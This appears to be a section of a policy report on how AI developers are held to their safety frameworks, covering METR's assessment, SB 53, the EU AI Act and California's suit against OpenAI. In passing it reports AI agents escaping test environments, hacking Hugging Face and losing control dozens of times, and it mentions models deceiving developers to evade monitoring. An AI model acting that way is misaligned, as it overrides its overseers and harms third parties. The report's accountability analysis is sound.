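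METR obtained better terms for a larger project at about the same time. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) covers a pilot assessment, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risk that AI agents inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. According to METR, the companies let it test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report but had no editorial control. METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything else important to its conclusions.

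That statement is valuable because readers learn from it how much the missing evidence matters without seeing the evidence. Companies still have some influence, because if one withholds permission to cite its most alarming evidence, METR can state its conclusion but readers will find it harder to judge whether it is right. Homewood and colleagues suggest giving fuller results to governments and major customers under confidentiality agreements, so that someone outside the company can check.

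### Government institutes

Government institutes avoid one of these conflicts because taxpayers fund them. They can also use secret intelligence about likely attackers, which private firms seldom have. In 2024 the UK institute said it was working with companies to test models before release and had completed several such tests. It did not think the science was mature enough for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe.

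Even with public funding, the institutes need developers to provide unreleased models, and versions without safeguards, for some of the most useful tests. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually give third parties non-public access under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. An institute that publishes a harsh report may worry about losing access to the next model, much as a private auditor worries about losing a client.

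Access also varies between institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, which includes computing power, data, funding and model access. It considers an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can make their own judgments and publish them freely, run and repeat the tests, and keep doing so over time.

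One paper examined 12 African evaluation projects and the roles of all ten institutes in three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. In the African projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partially independent. The joint tests were similarly divided, with the institutes that led each exercise also running the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any models. Some institutes, such as the EU's AI Office, had the opposite problem and ran tests that others had designed.

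These findings come from published documents, so they may miss unrecorded work, and 12 projects are too few to establish a general rule. Still, the distinction is useful for judging outside assessments. METR chose its own questions and reached its own conclusions about Anthropic's report, so it had authority over the design of its review. But Anthropic controlled most of the confidential evidence and could have blocked publication. METR could test the public version of Opus 4.6 without relying on that evidence. This is partly why it could reach a conclusion that Anthropic's own evidence did not support.

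## Holding a developer to account for a deviation

The hypothetical team discussed earlier cut its model's attempts per question from ten to one, although the developer had promised in its framework to use the strongest elicitation it knew. The team reported a score of 53%, low enough to avoid a laboratory study. Suppose the developer is a large Californian company, it has released the model, and its system card gives only the final score. One of the developer's testers objects after seeing the run logs.

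| Route | Who can start it | What they must show | Possible remedy | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Any employee | Grounds to suspect a breach | New tests, a corrected system card | Two OpenAI employees warned executives about monitoring, by their account without effect |
| Board | Directors | Enough to persuade the other directors | Delay or reversal of a release | No known reversal over a deviation |
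| Public criticism | Anyone | Enough to persuade readers | Corrections, loss of trust | Google corrected its account of Deep Think |
| Suit under SB 53 | California's attorney general | A broken framework or a misleading statement | Up to $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
| Suit under older state laws | Mainly the attorney general | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice, or a public nuisance | Court orders, surrender of profits, penalties | California's case against OpenAI, still undecided |
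| EU proceedings | The European Commission | An intentional or negligent breach of the AI Act | Fines, limits on market access | Investigations reportedly planned |

### Reports inside the company

The tester would probably start with a manager or a reporting channel. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for suspected breaches, according to GovAI, and promises to protect reporting staff from retaliation. This route also offers the easiest remedy, because the company can run the missing attempts and correct the card.

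The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Under this schedule, if a tester reports in mid-March and the company releases the model two weeks later, the directors may not hear of the report until June.

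SB 53 also forbids retaliation against "covered" employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. The tester would struggle to show the danger, since nobody knows what the laboratory study would have found. A violation is easier to show, because a developer that breaks its own framework violates the act.

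The tester's protection may therefore depend on which document contains the promise. If the developer promised strong elicitation only in a voluntary policy, and not in its SB 53 framework, the tester would need another ground for protection, such as a misleading statement in the system card.

If fired, the tester would first have to show that the report probably contributed to the firing. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the tester anyway. A court can issue an injunction before the case ends, and must consider whether the firing would discourage other employees from speaking up. But the act does not protect reports to journalists, and it does not clearly cover people who work for outside assessors. After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect staff who report harmful conduct, according to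 the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Nobody outside government knows how often employees use SB 53's reporting channels. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual report on what covered employees have disclosed, which should provide some evidence.

A board has more power than a manager because it can delay a release or reverse the decision. OpenAI's directors may also have a legal reason to get involved. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing POLITICO, describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed with the attorney general when it restructured in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. If OpenAI released the hypothetical model without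 its committee having seen the results with ten attempts, the attorney general could ask whether the review was adequate.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that every consequential decision should have a named owner, and that the company should record any challenge before it acts. They would give the challengers' names only to an outside supervisor, so that junior staff can object safely. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of times someone stopped a project. They also warn that a record provides no accountability if it cannot lead to consequences. The deviation log in the hypothetical case already names the head of testing, but the tester still needs someone with no stake in the release date who can order the missing attempts.

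### Public criticism

This deviation would be hard for an outside critic to spot because the system card omits the number of attempts. The cases Gallagher describes at the four companies came to light largely through scores and documents the companies had published. Critics are therefore more likely to catch a developer that reports its shortcuts than one that hides them.

Criticism can still lead to a correction, as it did with Deep Think, but it cannot settle who is right. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve, before a model ships, a dispute like the one between the Midas Project and OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The developer's interpretation therefore stands until a court rejects it, and by then the model may be obsolete.

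Clear promises make criticism more effective. GovAI argues that Anthropic's old commitment to pause meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would damage Anthropic's reputation more. If the company now called the risk unacceptable in a risk report and released the model anyway, this would probably attract less attention, because the company would not have broken a promise.

### What the attorney general would have to prove

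Only the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53. In the hypothetical case, the attorney general would have to prove that the framework promised the strongest known elicitation, that the company knew ten attempts were stronger than one, and that it used only one. The act does not require proof of harm or of intent to break the promise.

The best evidence would be the test plan of 2 March, but the company may no longer have it. SB 53 makes developers keep the unredacted versions of documents they publish with redactions for five years, but has no such rule for test plans or run logs. The company would not have to report the change itself either, because a weakened test is not a critical safety incident. Those incidents, which developers must report within 15 days, are events such as injuries caused by a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

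The system card raises a separate issue because SB 53 forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework. The score of 53% is accurate, but readers may assume that the company used the elicitation it promised. The company could reply that it published the score in good faith and that doing so was reasonable in the circumstances. This defence applies only to statements, so a developer that honestly misread its framework could avoid a penalty for saying it had complied but still owe one for failing to comply. The amount would depend on how severe the violation was.

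OpenAI explained its reading of the disputed clause in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. This strengthened its defence against a charge of misleading the public, but not its argument about what the clause required. The company told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and the allegation has no publicly known outcome.

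### Vague clauses, lenient judgements and weaker frameworks

The hypothetical developer made an unusually clear promise. If it had promised only "appropriate" elicitation, SB 53 would be much less useful. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that one attempt was inappropriate, and the company could easily find an expert to disagree. The act requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the internal use of models, but it does not specify how hard a developer must test or how much risk is too much.

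A lenient judgement is even harder to challenge. If the framework leaves a decision to a safety committee and the committee makes it, the developer has complied. The attorney general could still object if the committee skipped a required step or the company misdescribed its reasoning.

Developers may also weaken their frameworks, as long as they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer could loosen a clause on 1 March, release a model under the new rule on 10 March, and tell the public on 31 March. An investigator would need a dated internal record to confirm that the developer had not broken the clause before rewriting it. Anthropic's voluntary policy does not allow a delay between changing the text and publishing it.

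New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as Gallagher notes. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said it would carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and set a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Agreed amendments brought the act close to SB 53, so it probably treats vague clauses, lenient judgements and weakened frameworks similarly. It was due to take effect in January 2027.

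The EU's rules depend less on what a developer chooses to promise. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter calls for state-of-the-art elicitation. The table compares these rules with California's.

| | SB 53 | AI Act and code of practice |
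|---|---|---|
| Vague clause | The developer benefits from the doubt | The Commission can apply the act's own duties instead |
| Lenient judgement | Usually lawful if the developer follows its procedure and describes the result honestly | The Commission can test the model and reach its own conclusion |
| Weakened framework | Lawful if the developer publishes it with a reason within 30 days | Lawful only if the developer still meets the act's duties |

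In the hypothetical case, the Commission could object to the single attempts even if the company's framework did not mention elicitation. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now inspect models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has little experience of using these powers. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their AI agents escaped from test environments. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought an exemption for research put such tests outside the act. A weakened test of a model already on the market would be a simpler case.

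### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its first page, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. In the introduction, the state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but names neither the Preparedness Framework nor SB 53. The state thus uses the alleged violations mainly to support its claim that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. It might also use SB 53 indirectly, since the unfair competition law covers unlawful practices as well as misleading ones.

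The older laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53, which provides only a penalty for a broken framework. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's conduct, repayment of money gained through unfair competition, surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The nuisance claim also lets the state argue about danger directly, which it could do even if OpenAI had never published a framework. The state contends, according to the article, that unsafe tests could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than they benefit society.

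Bonta had opened a formal investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), described a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

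OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). He told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

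Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring and other safeguards. He said it could also produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. For a compliance reviewer, discovery may be more useful than a court order, because it could reveal test plans, run logs and internal objections that companies seldom publish. A settlement before trial could keep much of this private. Myrow also reports that 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in, and that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, which could take years.

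The suit is only a limited precedent for the hypothetical case. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. When a team quietly reduces the number of attempts in a test, there is no victim to report it, so the state would probably depend on the tester to disclose it.

### Laws that may change

Companies may also challenge the disclosure laws themselves. xAI has sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the law violates the US Constitution by compelling speech and forcing the company to reveal trade secrets. Sokhansanj warns in a legal commentary that companies could use the same arguments against other AI transparency laws. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which should make it easier to defend against the trade secret claim.

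Congress could override SB 53 too. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws in March 2026 without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, describes three later proposals from members of Congress that would each create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. None has become law.

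### Does a $1 million penalty deter anyone?

According to The Next Web, OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $75,000 a minute. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is therefore about 13 minutes of revenue.

This comparison makes the penalty look less significant than it is, because a developer that delays one model keeps selling its others. It is fairer to compare the penalty with the cost of the delay. OpenAI's revenue is about $761 million a week. If a week's delay lost the company 1% of that, the laboratory study would cost it $7.6 million for each week it held up the release. If the attorney general detected and proved half of all such deviations, the expected penalty for a single violation would be $500,000, about a fifteenth of the cost of a one-week delay.

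The table shows how many violations, each carrying the maximum penalty, it would take for the expected penalty to exceed the cost of a week's delay.

| Revenue lost during the week | Cost of delay | Violations needed if the state proves half of all cases | If it proves a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.76 million | 2 | 4 |
| 1% | $7.6 million | 16 | 39 |
| 10% | $76 million | 153 | 381 |

SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. A court might count the weakened test, the misleading score and the incomplete report as three violations. Three would be enough only in the first row, and only if the state could prove half of all cases.

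The other penalties vary widely. Under the unfair competition law, California would need 200 violations by both defendants to collect $1 million. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, but counting every customer who had relied on a misleading statement would make it far higher. The European maximum is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. If OpenAI's turnover in the previous year was a third of its current rate, the maximum fine would be about $400 million. Even with a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected fine would be $80 million, slightly more than the cost of delay in the last row. This is an upper limit, though, because regulators seldom impose the maximum.

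Court orders may matter more than any of the American penalties. If an order delayed OpenAI's next release by a month and the delay reduced its revenue by 1%, the company would lose over $30 million. It could also lose customers and staff after a public finding that it had broken its promises.

### Do penalties make companies promise less?

SB 53 punishes developers for breaking their promises but hardly requires them to promise anything specific. Suppose one company promises ten attempts per question and makes nine, while another promises "appropriate" elicitation and makes one. The first has violated its framework, while the second may well have complied, even though its test was much weaker. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

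Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 seems to confirm this concern. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the framework to be easy to meet.

GovAI is more sympathetic to modest promises, arguing that an honest account of what a company will do is better than a strong commitment it will not keep. If Anthropic had retained its promise to pause and relied on the exception for careless competitors, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. On this view, companies should weaken some promises because they were never credible.

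The penalty seems too small to explain why developers make weak promises. If a developer has a 20% chance of accidentally breaking a promise, and the state would prove half of such breaches, the expected penalty is at most $100,000. A large company would hardly abandon a useful commitment to save that much. Legal costs, embarrassing evidence and European fines are more plausible reasons. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause from a policy that it calls voluntary, so fear of SB 53 cannot easily explain that change. According to Gallagher, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such commitments once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns.

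Raising the penalty without setting minimum standards could still make matters worse by giving companies a real reason to promise less. Gallagher suggests following the example of US financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the standards. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. The policy analyst Dean Ball defends SB 53's lack of detail, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. This is a good argument against writing a fixed number of attempts into law, but an expert body could update such a number every few months.

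Courts could also treat deviations more leniently when a developer discloses them promptly and had good reasons. SB 53 already allows this to some extent by tying the penalty to the severity of the violation. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the decision by whether those responsible disclosed their evidence, stated their uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, rather than by the outcome. If people are punished for every bad outcome, they may behave like surgeons who keep their death rates low by turning away the sickest patients.

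Under that approach, the head of testing would be hard to defend, because the log gives no better reason than saving time and the system card leaves out the change.
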